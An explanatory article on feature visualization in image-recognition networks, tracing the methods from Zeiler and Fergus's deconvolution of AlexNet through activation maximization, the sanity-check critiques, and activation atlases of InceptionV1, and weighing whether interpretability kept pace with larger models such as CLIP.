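# Feature visualization from AlexNet to CLIP: did interpretability keep up as vision models grew?

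## The networks compared, and what keeping up would mean

Feature visualization is a family of methods for making pictures of what the parts of an image-recognition neural network respond to. A picture might show the curve, fur texture or dog's face that most strongly excites one small part of the network. Researchers make these pictures by tracing a response back to the pixels that caused it or by adjusting the pixels of a synthetic image until the response grows large. Feature visualization is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's internal computation piece by piece.

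Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, published pictures from the inner layers of a close copy of AlexNet, the classifier that had won the ImageNet image-recognition competition the year before. Most later research on feature visualization used InceptionV1, a 2014 Google classifier also called GoogLeNet. In 2021 the AI company OpenAI applied the same methods to CLIP, a model that had learned from captioned images instead of a fixed list of labels. The work from these eight years is one of the earliest records of how an interpretability method fared on larger and more capable models. Whether the method kept up depends on what grew between the three networks and on what the pictures are expected to show.

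### What a convolutional network computes

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. A convolutional network processes this grid in layers of filters, which are small blocks of weights, or numbers learned in training. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the first layer had 96 filters, each covering 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, so each had 147 weights. The network lays a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. The sum is large when the patch resembles the pattern in the filter. The network then moves the filter two pixels along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole image. Because the weights are the same at every position, a filter that detects vertical edges can detect them anywhere in the image.

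Next comes rectification: the network replaces every negative sum with zero. This looks like a trifle, but without some such step a stack of layers would collapse mathematically into a single layer, and depth would add nothing. For filter $k$ at position $(u,v)$, moving one step at a time, the two operations together are

$$a_k(u,v)=\max\Big(0,\; b_k+\sum_{c,i,j} w_k(c,i,j)\,x_c(u+i,\,v+j)\Big)$$

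where $x_c$ is the $c$-th input grid, $w_k$ holds the filter's weights and $b_k$ is a learned constant. Many layers then apply max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Pooling shrinks the grid and makes the result less sensitive to small shifts of the object. After pooling, Zeiler and Fergus's first layer delivers 96 grids of 55 by 55 numbers, one grid per filter.

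The second layer takes those 96 grids as its input, just as the first layer took the three colours, so its filters respond to combinations of first-layer patterns. The third layer's filters respond to combinations of second-layer patterns, and so on. AlexNet and its relatives end with fully connected layers, in which every unit has a separate weight for each input number. The last of these layers produces one score $z_k$ for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Training uses labelled images and repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that raises the probability of the right label.

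Nobody chooses the filters by hand, so researchers need pictures to see what the filters detect. A first-layer filter can be displayed directly as a tiny colour image. But a fourth-layer filter is a table of weights on the outputs of other filters, and looking at the table reveals very little.

Interpretability researchers usually treat one filter, with its responses at all positions, as one neuron, often also called a channel or unit. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton instead counted every position separately in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the 2012 paper that introduced AlexNet, so they reported 650,000 neurons. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs, and a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a dog's face.

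### Four networks

The table adds ResNet-50 to the three networks already named because RN50x4, the CLIP model OpenAI studied most closely, is an enlarged version of it.

| Network | Parameters | Layers with weights | Neurons in last convolutional stage | Training images | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 60 million | 8 | 256 | 1.2 million | one of 1,000 class labels |
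| InceptionV1 (2014) | 6.8 million | 22 | 1,024 | about 1.2 million | one of 1,000 class labels |
| ResNet-50 (2015) | 25.5 million | 50 | 2,048 | 1.28 million | one of 1,000 class labels |
| CLIP RN50x4 (2021), image half | about 87 million | about 80 | 2,560 | 400 million | which caption belongs to which image |

Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, nearly all of them weights. Their count fell by almost nine-tenths between AlexNet and InceptionV1. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Going deeper with convolutions* that their network had twelve times fewer parameters than AlexNet, but their layer-by-layer figures add up to about 6.8 million, which is closer to nine times fewer.

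Two design choices account for most of the saving in weights. First, InceptionV1 consists largely of modules that run filters of several sizes side by side and stack the results, and within each module, 1 by 1 filters reduce the number of input grids before the larger filters run. In the first module, applying 32 filters of 5 by 5 directly to 192 grids would take 153,600 weights. Reducing the 192 grids to 16 beforehand brings the total to 15,872. Second, the network averages each of its 1,024 final grids to a single number before computing class scores. The last layer therefore has about a million weights, instead of the 50 million it would need if it received all 7 by 7 positions of every grid.

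ResNet-50 went deeper by using shortcut connections. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) had found in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* that simply stacking more layers increased error. A plain 34-layer network had an error rate of 28.5%, against 27.9% for an 18-layer one, and its error was also higher on the training images. With a shortcut, a block of two or three layers computes a correction $F(x)$ and the network adds it to the block's input $x$, so the output is $F(x)+x$. This reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.0%. It also affects interpretation, because a neuron at a block's output carries a running total of contributions from many blocks. The parameter count in the table comes from the survey *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017).

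CLIP changed the training task from classifying images to matching them with captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes a model with an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the image encoder turns each image into a vector $I_i$, the text encoder turns each caption into a vector $T_j$, and the products $I_i \cdot T_j$ fill an $N$ by $N$ table. Training raises the $N$ entries where image and caption belong together and lowers the rest. This procedure uses no list of classes, so anything that people mention in captions, from a film character to a mood, can be worth representing.

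The figure of 87 million parameters for CLIP's image encoder is an estimate from file sizes on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The complete model is 714 MB (*resnet50x4_clip.openai / open_clip_model.safetensors*) and the text encoder is 365 MB (*RN50x4__openai*). At four bytes per parameter, the difference comes to about 87 million parameters. Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50x4_clip_gap.openai* gives 65.7 million, apparently for a version without the final pooling layer.

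### What grew

Whether one of these networks is "larger" than another therefore depends on the measure. CLIP's image encoder has about 13 times as many parameters as InceptionV1 but only about 1.5 times as many as AlexNet. Depth and width rose at every step. Width matters most to someone who has to read neurons one by one, and the last convolutional stage grew from 256 neurons to 2,560. The amount of training data barely changed for three generations, then grew roughly 300-fold. The kind of training signal did not change until 2021.

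Model size, dataset size, training objective and architecture all changed between InceptionV1 and CLIP. If CLIP's neurons turn out easier or harder to understand, the comparison alone cannot show which change was responsible. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tried to separate the effects of model size and dataset size. To test the effect of data, they compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a CLIP-trained ResNet-50, which has roughly the same architecture. This does not isolate the amount of data, because the CLIP version also learned from captions instead of labels. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire ran a cleaner test of size by training versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes.

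### Five senses of keeping up

At a minimum, keeping up means that feature visualization still produces a picture when applied to a new network. OpenAI reported in 2021 that many of the classical techniques were "directly applicable to CLIP". This was not guaranteed, because earlier researchers had tuned the settings mostly for GoogLeNet, as Zimmermann and colleagues point out. They had to devise a procedure for choosing the most important settings separately for each model. For vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate them by a mechanism called attention, they found no generally accepted method and left the synthetic pictures out.

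A picture can also stay readable, meaning that a person can look at it and say what the neuron is for. OpenAI made this kind of claim when it said that most neurons in CLIP RN50x4 are "readily interpretable". Readability is hard to measure because the people judging the pictures are often the people who made them, and a neuron with a plausible name may still respond to many other things.

A stricter standard is that a picture explains a neuron only if someone who has seen it can predict how the neuron will respond to a new image. Zimmermann and colleagues measured this with a forced-choice test. A participant sees nine images that strongly activate a neuron and nine that activate it weakly, then must say which of two new photographs activates it more. Guessing gives 50%. The test is useful because an explanation can fail it, but it is narrow because a person can score well without knowing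 how the rest of the network uses the neuron's output.

Another measure is coverage, the share of the network that the explanations reach. InceptionV1's nine modules have 5,488 output neurons in total. A team that explains fifty of them, and later fifty in a much wider network, has covered a smaller share the second time, however good the pictures. Counting neurons may also overstate how much the method explains. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognize a photograph taken in San Francisco, but they found no San Francisco neuron, so a complete catalogue of neuron pictures could miss at least one of CLIP's abilities.

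Finally, a method keeps up if it keeps producing results people can use, such as a repair, a warning or a better design. Zeiler and Fergus saw from their pictures that AlexNet's first two layers were losing information, made the first-layer filters smaller and more closely spaced, and got a more accurate classifier. They needed pictures of only those two layers, so a method can be very useful while covering little of a network. There is no reason to expect the five to rise and fall together.

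### The views in dispute

Some researchers hold that the methods carried over to later networks. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues argued that studying neurons and the connections between them can reveal meaningful algorithms in a network's weights. OpenAI's work on CLIP extended the study of neurons to a model with much broader training. The evidence for this view is mainly how readable the feature visualizations are, along with experiments on what particular neurons do.

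Others think feature visualizations explain less than they seem to. Zimmermann and colleagues tested how well people could interpret nine vision models and found none of the newer ones easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Real photographs that strongly activate a neuron also helped participants more than synthetic images did.

Another view is that single neurons were the wrong thing to study. Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, wrote in 2023 that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". One proposed reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. If so, even a clearer picture of a neuron would show a mixture of features.

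The most recent view reverses that diagnosis and holds that the networks were readable all along, and that the tools and architectures were at fault. Cammarata, who had helped write *Zoom In* six years earlier, proposed this as a working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, Cammarata judges 99 to 100% of them easy to interpret. A month later, Shone and Dunlap reported supporting evidence from language models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For vision, the forced-choice test poses an obvious problem for the hypothesis. If better architectures make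 neurons easier to interpret, participants should have done better on the networks that came after GoogLeNet, but they did not.

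## How the pictures are made, from deconvolution to optimized images

The 2013 work on AlexNet made its pictures by deconvolution, which traces a neuron's response back to the pixels of a photograph. Most later work on InceptionV1 and CLIP used activation maximization, which adjusts a synthetic image until the neuron responds strongly. With both methods, part of the picture comes from the method itself, and researchers took several years to find out how much.

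### Tracing a response back to the pixels

Zeiler and Fergus ran a photograph through the network and picked one activation, meaning one neuron at one position. They set every other activation in that layer to zero. Then they worked back down through the layers, undoing each operation, until they reached a grid of pixel values.

Pooling is the difficult step to undo, because a pooled value doesn't record where in its neighbourhood it came from. Zeiler and Fergus therefore recorded the position of every maximum during the forward pass. On the way back down, they put each value in its recorded position with zeros around it, rectified the result, and applied the layer's own filters in transposed form. Where a filter normally turns a patch into one number, a transposed filter takes one number, multiplies a copy of the filter by it, and places that copy on the layer below. Overlapping copies are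 added together.

A one-dimensional image of five pixels, (1, 1, 4, 4, 2), with a light bar at pixels 3 and 4, can illustrate the whole procedure. Suppose the first layer has two filters, each two pixels wide. Filter A = (−1, 1) detects a step from dark to light, and filter B = (1, −1) detects a step from light to dark. The network rectifies their sums and pools them in pairs. A second-layer neuron then weights the pooled outputs by (1, −1) for A and (0, 1) for B. It responds to a dark-to-light step on the left and a light-to-dark step on the right, while a dark-to-light step on the right reduces its activation. For this image, its activation is 3 + 2 = 5.

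| Step | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Up: rectified sums | (0, 3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 2) |
| Up: after pooling | (3, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Down: 5 times the second-layer weights | (5, −5) | (0, 5) |
| Down: after undoing the pooling | (0, 5, −5, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 5) |
| Down: after rectification | (0, 5, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 5) |
| Down: painted onto the pixels | (0, −5, 5, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 5, −5) |

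The last row adds up to (0, −5, 5, 5, −5), a light bar with dark borders, in the right place. The original image rose by 3 at the left edge and dropped by only 2 at the right, but both edges come out equally strong. Their strengths come from the weights, and the photograph contributes only the starting value and the recorded positions. Rectification has also removed the −5, so the picture shows what raised the neuron's activation but not what lowered it.

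Each projection shows how a neuron responded to one photograph. Zeiler and Fergus therefore projected the nine strongest activations of each neuron they displayed, taken from across ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and printed the nine photograph patches alongside. They used their repaired version of AlexNet, which has the same five convolutional layers. First-layer filters need no projection, and most are edges at various angles or blobs of colour. Second-layer neurons responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and third-layer neurons to textures such as mesh and to printed text. Fourth-layer neurons were more specific to particular classes, responding to features such as dog faces and birds' legs. Fifth-layer neurons responded to whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs.

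Sometimes the projections revealed a theme that the photographs alone did not. The nine patches for one fifth-layer neuron seemed to have nothing in common, but their projections highlighted the grass in the background.

### The repair of AlexNet

Zeiler and Fergus also examined the original AlexNet and found two faults. The first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. The second-layer pictures contained aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a grid samples fine detail too coarsely. They blamed the aliasing on AlexNet's stride, which moved its 11 by 11 filters across the image four pixels at a time. They cut the filters to 7 by 7 and the stride to two pixels. The aliasing disappeared from the second layer, and fewer first-layer filters were "dead".

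The new network also classified images more accurately than the paper's copy of AlexNet. On the validation images, top-5 error, the share of images for which the right label is not among the network's five best guesses, fell from 18.1% to 16.5%. The error on the single best guess fell from 40.5% to 38.4%. The changes prompted by the pictures may not explain all of this improvement, because the new network also restored connections between neurons that AlexNet had left out when its designers split layers 3 to 5 across two graphics processors. The published figures do not separate the effect of those connections from that of the other changes. Half of the diagnosis came from displaying the first-layer filters, without any deconvolution. Still, few later uses of feature visualization led to such a concrete improvement in a network.

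### How much of the picture comes from the photograph

Deconvolution is closely related to backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients. The gradient of an activation gives, for every pixel, how much the activation would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Backpropagation computes it layer by layer from the top down. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) proved that deconvolution is identical to backpropagation at filters and pooling steps and differs only at the rectifier. Let $y$ be the sum a neuron computed in the forward pass, before rectification, and let $R$ be the value passed back to it from the layer above.

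| Method | Rule at the rectifier |
|---|---|
| Gradient | keep $R$ if $y>0$, otherwise 0 |
| Deconvolution | keep $R$ if $R>0$, otherwise 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | keep $R$ if $y>0$ and $R>0$, otherwise 0 |

Guided backpropagation, a 2014 variant, combines the other two rules and gives even cleaner pictures. Of the three, only the gradient measures how the pixels influence the activation. In the worked example, deconvolution dropped the −5 because it was negative. The gradient would also have dropped it, but only because filter A had output zero at that spot. If A had been active there, the gradient would have kept the −5. Zeiler and Fergus mention in a footnote that they tried the gradient's rule and found the pictures "significantly less clear".

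Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out where the extra clarity comes from. They considered a network with random weights, which has learned nothing at all, and proved that guided backpropagation on such a network approximately returns the input photograph. Take one patch $y$ of the image and a large number of random filters $w$. The filters that fire are those with $w\cdot y>0$, which means they all point to the same side as the patch. Their sideways components cancel, and the average points along the patch itself:

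$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,w \mid w\cdot y>0\,]\;\propto\; y$$

Guided backpropagation reconstructs each image patch because it adds up the filters that fired, using only positive weights. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, about a thousand are enough to keep the reconstruction error below 0.1.

Deconvolution does not check which filters fired, so on a random network without pooling it produces noise. But with max pooling, the recorded positions carry nearly the same information, because the largest value in a neighbourhood usually belongs to a filter that fired. Deconvolution then redraws the photograph too, with some texture-like flaws. Nie and colleagues confirmed this on VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier. With random weights, both methods reproduced a photograph of a cat in fine detail. With trained weights, the pictures hardly changed when the researchers traced back the score of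 a different class. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient picture changed greatly, but the pictures from the other two methods stayed almost the same.

In the same year, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a general test for saliency maps, which show which pixels mattered for a network's output, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They made maps for Inception v3, a successor of InceptionV1, then replaced its trained weights with random ones, block by block from the top layer down, remaking the maps after each step. If a map reflects what the network has learned, it ought to change. Maps based on the plain gradient did, but those from guided backpropagation stayed the same however much of the network was randomized. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels.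 The maps from guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which would look plausible to anyone inspecting them. An ordinary edge detector, which involves no network, produced strikingly similar pictures.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputed the test, arguing that its outcome depends on the task and the images. With composite images in which only one of several objects determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its maps for a trained network looked clearly different from those for a random one. The original test is still used, for instance in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

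The criticism does not fully discredit the 2013 pictures. Adebayo and colleagues tested guided backpropagation, not deconvolution, and both critical papers traced back class scores, whereas Zeiler and Fergus traced individual neurons in convolutional layers. Nie and colleagues attribute the insensitivity to class mainly to the fully connected layers, which blend everything below them in nearly the same way for every class. They also found that trained convolutional layers filter out parts of the photograph, so the pictures only partly redraw it and depend on what those layers have learned.

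There is also some direct evidence for the pictures. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across three test photographs and recorded the activity of the most active fifth-layer neuron. The activity fell sharply when the square covered the region that appeared in the neuron's picture. The objection does not apply to this check, which uses only the forward pass, but it covered only three photographs. It supports the pictures as a guide to where in the photograph a neuron responded, but does not establish that the crisp eyes and noses within that region reflect the neuron's preferences, since the detail could come from the photograph. The objection also does not apply to the choice of the nine photographs, which requires no projection.

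### Searching for the best image

Activation maximization gets rid of the photograph. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, had introduced it four years before Zeiler and Fergus's paper. They began by asking which images in a dataset activate a neuron most, then observed that there was no need to restrict the search to a dataset. One can look for the best of all possible images of a fixed overall contrast $\rho$:

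$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} a(x)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the neuron's activation for the image $x$. They started from random pixels, then repeatedly moved the pixels a small step along the gradient of $a(x)$ and rescaled the image to the fixed contrast, until the activation stopped rising. Their networks were small and trained on handwritten digits or on patches of 12 by 12 pixels. For a given neuron, most of nine random starts led to roughly the same picture, which surprised them. The pictures mostly activated the neuron they were made for and few others.

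Simonyan and colleagues brought the method to an ImageNet classifier similar to AlexNet. Instead of fixing the contrast they subtracted a penalty for it, and maximized

$$S_c(x)-\lambda\|x\|^2$$

where $S_c$ is the score of class $c$ before the softmax and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They used the score because the softmax probability of a class also rises when the scores of all other classes fall, and an image optimized for probability may do no more than suppress the competition. Replacing $S_c$ with the activation of any neuron gives the objective behind most later work: activation minus a penalty on the image.

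For a neuron that simply computes $w\cdot x$, the answer can be written down. The gradient of $w\cdot x-\lambda\|x\|^2$ is $w-2\lambda x$, and it is zero at

$$x^{*}=\frac{w}{2\lambda}$$

The objective curves downward everywhere, so this is the maximum. The best image is a scaled copy of the filter, and $\lambda$ affects only its contrast. For filter A above, with $\lambda=0.1$, the best image is (−5, 5), the same pattern that deconvolution produced. Without the penalty, no image would be best, because doubling the contrast would always double the activation.

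A deep network with rectifiers also behaves linearly as long as the same neurons stay on. But its effective filter, the gradient $\nabla a(x)$, changes whenever the image changes enough to switch some neuron on or off. The same calculation then gives only a condition that the finished picture $x^{*}$ must satisfy, $x^{*}=\nabla a(x^{*})/(2\lambda)$. The picture is a scaled copy of the gradient at $x^{*}$, so any noise in the gradient ends up in the picture.

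### Noise and fooling images

The gradient contains a lot of noise. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) suggested one reason. Natural images contain much more coarse variation than fine detail, so first-layer filters for coarse patterns respond more strongly. In a network very close to AlexNet, the five edge filters for the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, against 5.4 for the five finest. Second-layer neurons probably need larger weights on the fine filters to make use of both. On photographs, the larger weights offset the weaker activations. But an optimizer can add any amount of fine detail, and the large weights make this the easiest way to raise the activation.

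The network's architecture also contributes to the noise. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) showed that pooling and filters with a stride above one create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, because some pixels feed into more of the calculation than their neighbours. They considered this an important part of the explanation but did not claim to understand the noise fully.

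A deeper problem is that most possible images look nothing like photographs, and training does not teach a network how to respond to them. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that AlexNet would classify confidently, using an evolutionary algorithm, which alters images at random and keeps those that score higher. Starting from random pixels, they produced images for 45 of the 1,000 classes that looked like television static but that AlexNet assigned to the class with at least 99% probability. An algorithm that favoured regular patterns succeeded for most classes, and the median confidence reached 88%. People could not recognize the objects, although many images contained a distinctive detail, such as red stitching on white for a baseball.

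So a high activation doesn't guarantee an informative picture. When some of the same researchers later tried to improve the pictures, they found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognizable it was. The basic method optimizes only the activation, so something else has to make the pictures recognizable.

### Blur, DeepDream and learned priors

In practice it came from restricting the search to images that resemble photographs in some respect. Yosinski and colleagues did this by alternating two steps. They moved the image along the gradient, then applied an operation $r$ that made it slightly more natural:

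$$x\leftarrow r\big(x+\eta\,\nabla a(x)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. They tried four such operations. Shrinking all pixel values a little prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating. Blurring removes fine detail, on the assumption that the neuron does not depend on it, which penalizes genuine sharp edges along with the noise. The last two set pixels to zero if they were faint or contributed little to the activation, on the assumption that one main object should stand on an empty background.

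The researchers generated pictures with 300 random combinations of settings and picked four combinations by eye. Their favorite used slight shrinking and a blur every fourth step, and neither of the other two operations. This is a reasonable way to get good pictures, but it means human taste shaped them before anyone used them as evidence of what neurons do.

The optimized images contained information that dataset examples lacked. One fifth-layer neuron responded to dog faces, and the nine photographs that activated it most strongly contained no flowers. But it also fired for flowers on a blanket in front of a webcam, and flower-like shapes were partly visible in its optimized images.

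DeepDream, presented at Google in June 2015 in *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), made optimized images famous. It can start from any photograph and amplify everything that a chosen layer already detects. The usual objective is the sum of the layer's squared activations, whose gradient is $2\sum_i a_i\nabla a_i$. Each neuron therefore changes the image towards the pattern that activates it, in proportion to how active it already is. A cloud that faintly resembles a bird becomes more birdlike, which makes the bird neurons respond more strongly, and after enough rounds the cloud becomes a detailed bird. Animals filled the skies in these images because the network had learned mostly from pictures of animals.

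This is a rather blunt way to study single neurons, but the same work also included class pictures optimized from noise, with neighbouring pixels constrained to be correlated as they are in photographs. The pictures for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The network had apparently learned the arm as part of the object, perhaps because no training photograph showed a dumbbell without one. *Feature Visualization* also credits Mordvintsev and colleagues with introducing jitter, a small random shift of the image before each optimization step, which later became standard.

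A learned image prior is a much stronger restriction. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a second network, a generator $G$, which turns a short list of numbers $y$ into a realistic image. They left the pixels alone and optimized the list:

$$y^{*}=\arg\max_{y}\; a\big(G(y)\big)-\lambda\|y\|$$

The search was now limited to images the generator could draw, and the results looked almost like photographs. However, that realism might come from the generator and reveal little about the neuron. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of altered images. The altered images were cut into quarters and shuffled for one classifier, had their colour channels swapped for another, and were blurred for the third. Using the same generator, they got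 shuffled, miscoloured and blurry pictures for the altered classes and normal pictures for the ordinary ones. The pictures therefore reflect gross properties of what a neuron has learned. It is harder to say whether they can be trusted for subtler properties, and the generator drew human and animal faces poorly.

This work also includes an early comparison across architectures. The generator was trained to reconstruct images from the internal activations of CaffeNet, a minor variant of AlexNet. The pictures were best for CaffeNet itself, worse for InceptionV1 and worse again for the 50-layer ResNet, although all three networks were trained on the same photographs. The researchers suggested that the generator suited networks similar to CaffeNet, or that gradients degraded more in deeper networks, but they did not settle which was right. Training a new generator for every network would have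 taken a lot of computation, and few people did it.

### The recipe that became standard

*Feature Visualization* ordered all these methods by how strongly they restrict the image. With no restriction, the result is noise. At the other extreme are dataset examples, which are realistic but may contain things that merely tend to occur alongside what the neuron responds to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert chose weak restrictions and found that simple ones were enough, provided they also changed how the computer represents the image.

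Their main change was to describe the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies (its Fourier representation) and to optimize the strength of each wave. They scaled the waves so that each frequency carried as much energy as the next in a typical photograph, and separated the colour channels in a similar way. Write the image as $x=Bz$, where $z$ lists the scaled wave strengths and $B$ turns them into pixels. A plain gradient step in $z$ moves the pixels by

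$$\Delta x=\eta\,BB^{\top}\nabla_x a$$

In natural images, the strength of a wave falls roughly in inverse proportion to its frequency $f$. If $B$ contains a factor of $1/f$, the step contains $1/f^2$, so a wave ten times finer grows a hundred times more slowly. Every image is still possible, and the change does not alter which one is best. But broad shapes form first, and in practice the optimizer stops long before the fine noise reaches its full strength. The three researchers could not tell whether the change only speeds up the search or also leads it to different images.

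The second ingredient is transformation robustness. At each of the full recipe's 2,560 steps, the program shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels before computing the gradient. The image must therefore activate the neuron in all these versions. A checkerboard pattern that depends on exact alignment with the filters stops activating the neuron when it moves by a pixel, while a curve or an eye still works. This assumes that the things a neuron responds to in real photographs also tolerate small movements, which seems safe for objects but less so for a neuron tuned to one very fine texture.

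A single optimized image can still mislead by showing only one of the things that activate a neuron. To counter this, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimized several images at once and added a diversity term that rewards them for being different. For each image $m$ they computed a table $G_m$ of how strongly each pair of neurons in a layer fires at the same positions, which summarizes the image's textures. The term is the negative similarity of these tables, summed over all pairs of images:

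$$-\sum_{m}\sum_{n\neq m}\frac{G_m\cdot G_n}{\|G_m\|\,\|G_n\|}$$

One InceptionV1 neuron shows why it helps to optimize a diverse set of images instead of just one. Its single optimized image had eyes and downward curves, and looked like the top of a dog's head. Some of the diverse images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the neuron responds mainly to fur texture. Dataset examples broadly supported this, including a spoon with the colour and texture of fur. A drawback is that the diversity term sometimes adds eyes or other details unrelated to the neuron.

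Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, announced Lucid, a software library that implements this method, with notebooks that reproduced the pictures with one click. The same optimization can target a group of neurons, and later maps of InceptionV1 depended on that. *Feature Visualization* took its examples and its appendix of pictures for every channel from InceptionV1, and judged the settings by how the pictures looked. When these settings give a murky picture for another network, the neuron may be hard to interpret, or the settings may not suit that network.

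## The case that the methods kept up: mapping InceptionV1

By 2018, anyone with the Lucid library could make a picture for each of InceptionV1's several thousand neurons. But that many separate pictures are hard to take in, and the network rarely uses a neuron on its own. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) compares neurons to the letters of the alphabet, which reveal far less about what English can express than common words do. The team, from Google and OpenAI, therefore mapped the combinations of neurons that fire together in a layer. A year later, an overlapping group at OpenAI began to publish work on the weights that build each layer's features from those of the layer before.

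The optimists' case rests on InceptionV1, which was deeper and more accurate than AlexNet. Researchers still explained it in larger pieces and in finer detail than anyone had managed for AlexNet.

### Building an activation atlas

An activation atlas is a map of the patterns of activity that occur in one layer. Its raw material is the activation vector, which lists the activations of all the layer's neurons at one position in an image. In mixed4c, a layer about halfway through InceptionV1, each vector has 512 numbers. (The names of the network's nine modules run from mixed3a to mixed5b.)

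Carter and colleagues ran a million random ImageNet training images through the network and kept one activation vector from each, taken at a random position away from the edges. They used an algorithm called UMAP to place the vectors on a plane so that similar ones were mostly close together. They then laid a grid over the plane, averaged the vectors within each cell, and turned each average into a picture by feature inversion, which searches for an image that makes the network produce a given activation vector.

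Feature inversion needs a different objective from the one for single neurons. If $v$ is the target vector and $h$ is the vector that the current image produces, the obvious choice is to maximize the product $h\cdot v$. But this product can become large simply because $h$ is long, even if $h$ points in a rather different direction from $v$. Carter and colleagues therefore multiplied it by a power of the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

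$$(h\cdot v)\left(\frac{h\cdot v}{\|h\|\,\|v\|}\right)^{n}$$

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the target is $v=(1,0)$, so only the first should fire. An image that produces $h=(2,0)$ matches the target's direction exactly, and its dot product with $v$ is 2. An image that produces $h=(3,4)$ mostly excites the wrong neuron, but its dot product is 3, so it scores higher under the plain objective. The cosines are 1 and 0.6. With $n=4$, the scores become 2 and 0.39, so the first image now scores higher. *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019), which reused the method, gives 4 as the exponent and keeps the cosine factor from falling below 0.1. Carter and colleagues also "whitened" the activation space, rescaling it so that the vectors vary about equally in every direction. This improved the pictures, but the researchers did not fully understand why.

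Each cell also carries the name of the class it most supports. To find it, the researchers estimated how much each activation vector contributed to the score $z_c$ of each class $c$:

$$h\cdot\nabla_h z_c$$

The estimate multiplies each activation by the rate at which the score rises with it. In mixed5b, the last module, it is exact apart from a constant, because the network then only averages over positions and takes a weighted sum. In earlier layers, it treats all later layers as linear. The researchers then averaged the contributions over all the vectors in a cell. In early layers the averages are tiny and the class names fairly arbitrary, since a patch of texture without its surroundings is weak evidence for any class.

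### From textures to objects

The atlases change between the early and late layers. In mixed3b, most cells contain textures and simple patterns. By mixed4c they contain eyes, leaves, water and other features that many classes share, and by mixed5b they correspond closely to the classes themselves. In a Google post, Carter (2019) followed the cells that support "cabbage" through these three layers. The first pictures were very unspecific, the next clearly showed leaves but could have been of any plant, and the last showed leaves curled into balls.

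Regions of the map also split in later layers. In mixed4a, one vague area covered mammals. By the next module, animals and people had separated, with some fruit and other food between them. Other concepts merged. In mixed4c, separate cells for sand and water both supported the class "sandbar", and mixed5b had cells that combined the two.

For the class "fireboat", the atlas of mixed4d highlighted three clusters, which showed windows, cranes and water. The windows supported "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat". The main difference between the two classes was the background, which was water for fireboats and buildings for streetcars. This explains the classification better than a picture of the "fireboat" neuron alone would, because it shows the parts and what each contributes. The architecture partly explains the trend from textures to objects, since neurons in later layers cover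 more of the image, but it does not determine that windows and cranes appear as separate parts of a fireboat.

### Predicting errors from the map

Carter and colleagues also used the atlases to predict the network's mistakes. They picked two similar classes and collected the activation vectors that contributed strongly to them. They plotted a picture of each vector, positioned horizontally by how much it favoured one class over the other. Pictures near either edge suggested what the network used to tell the classes apart.

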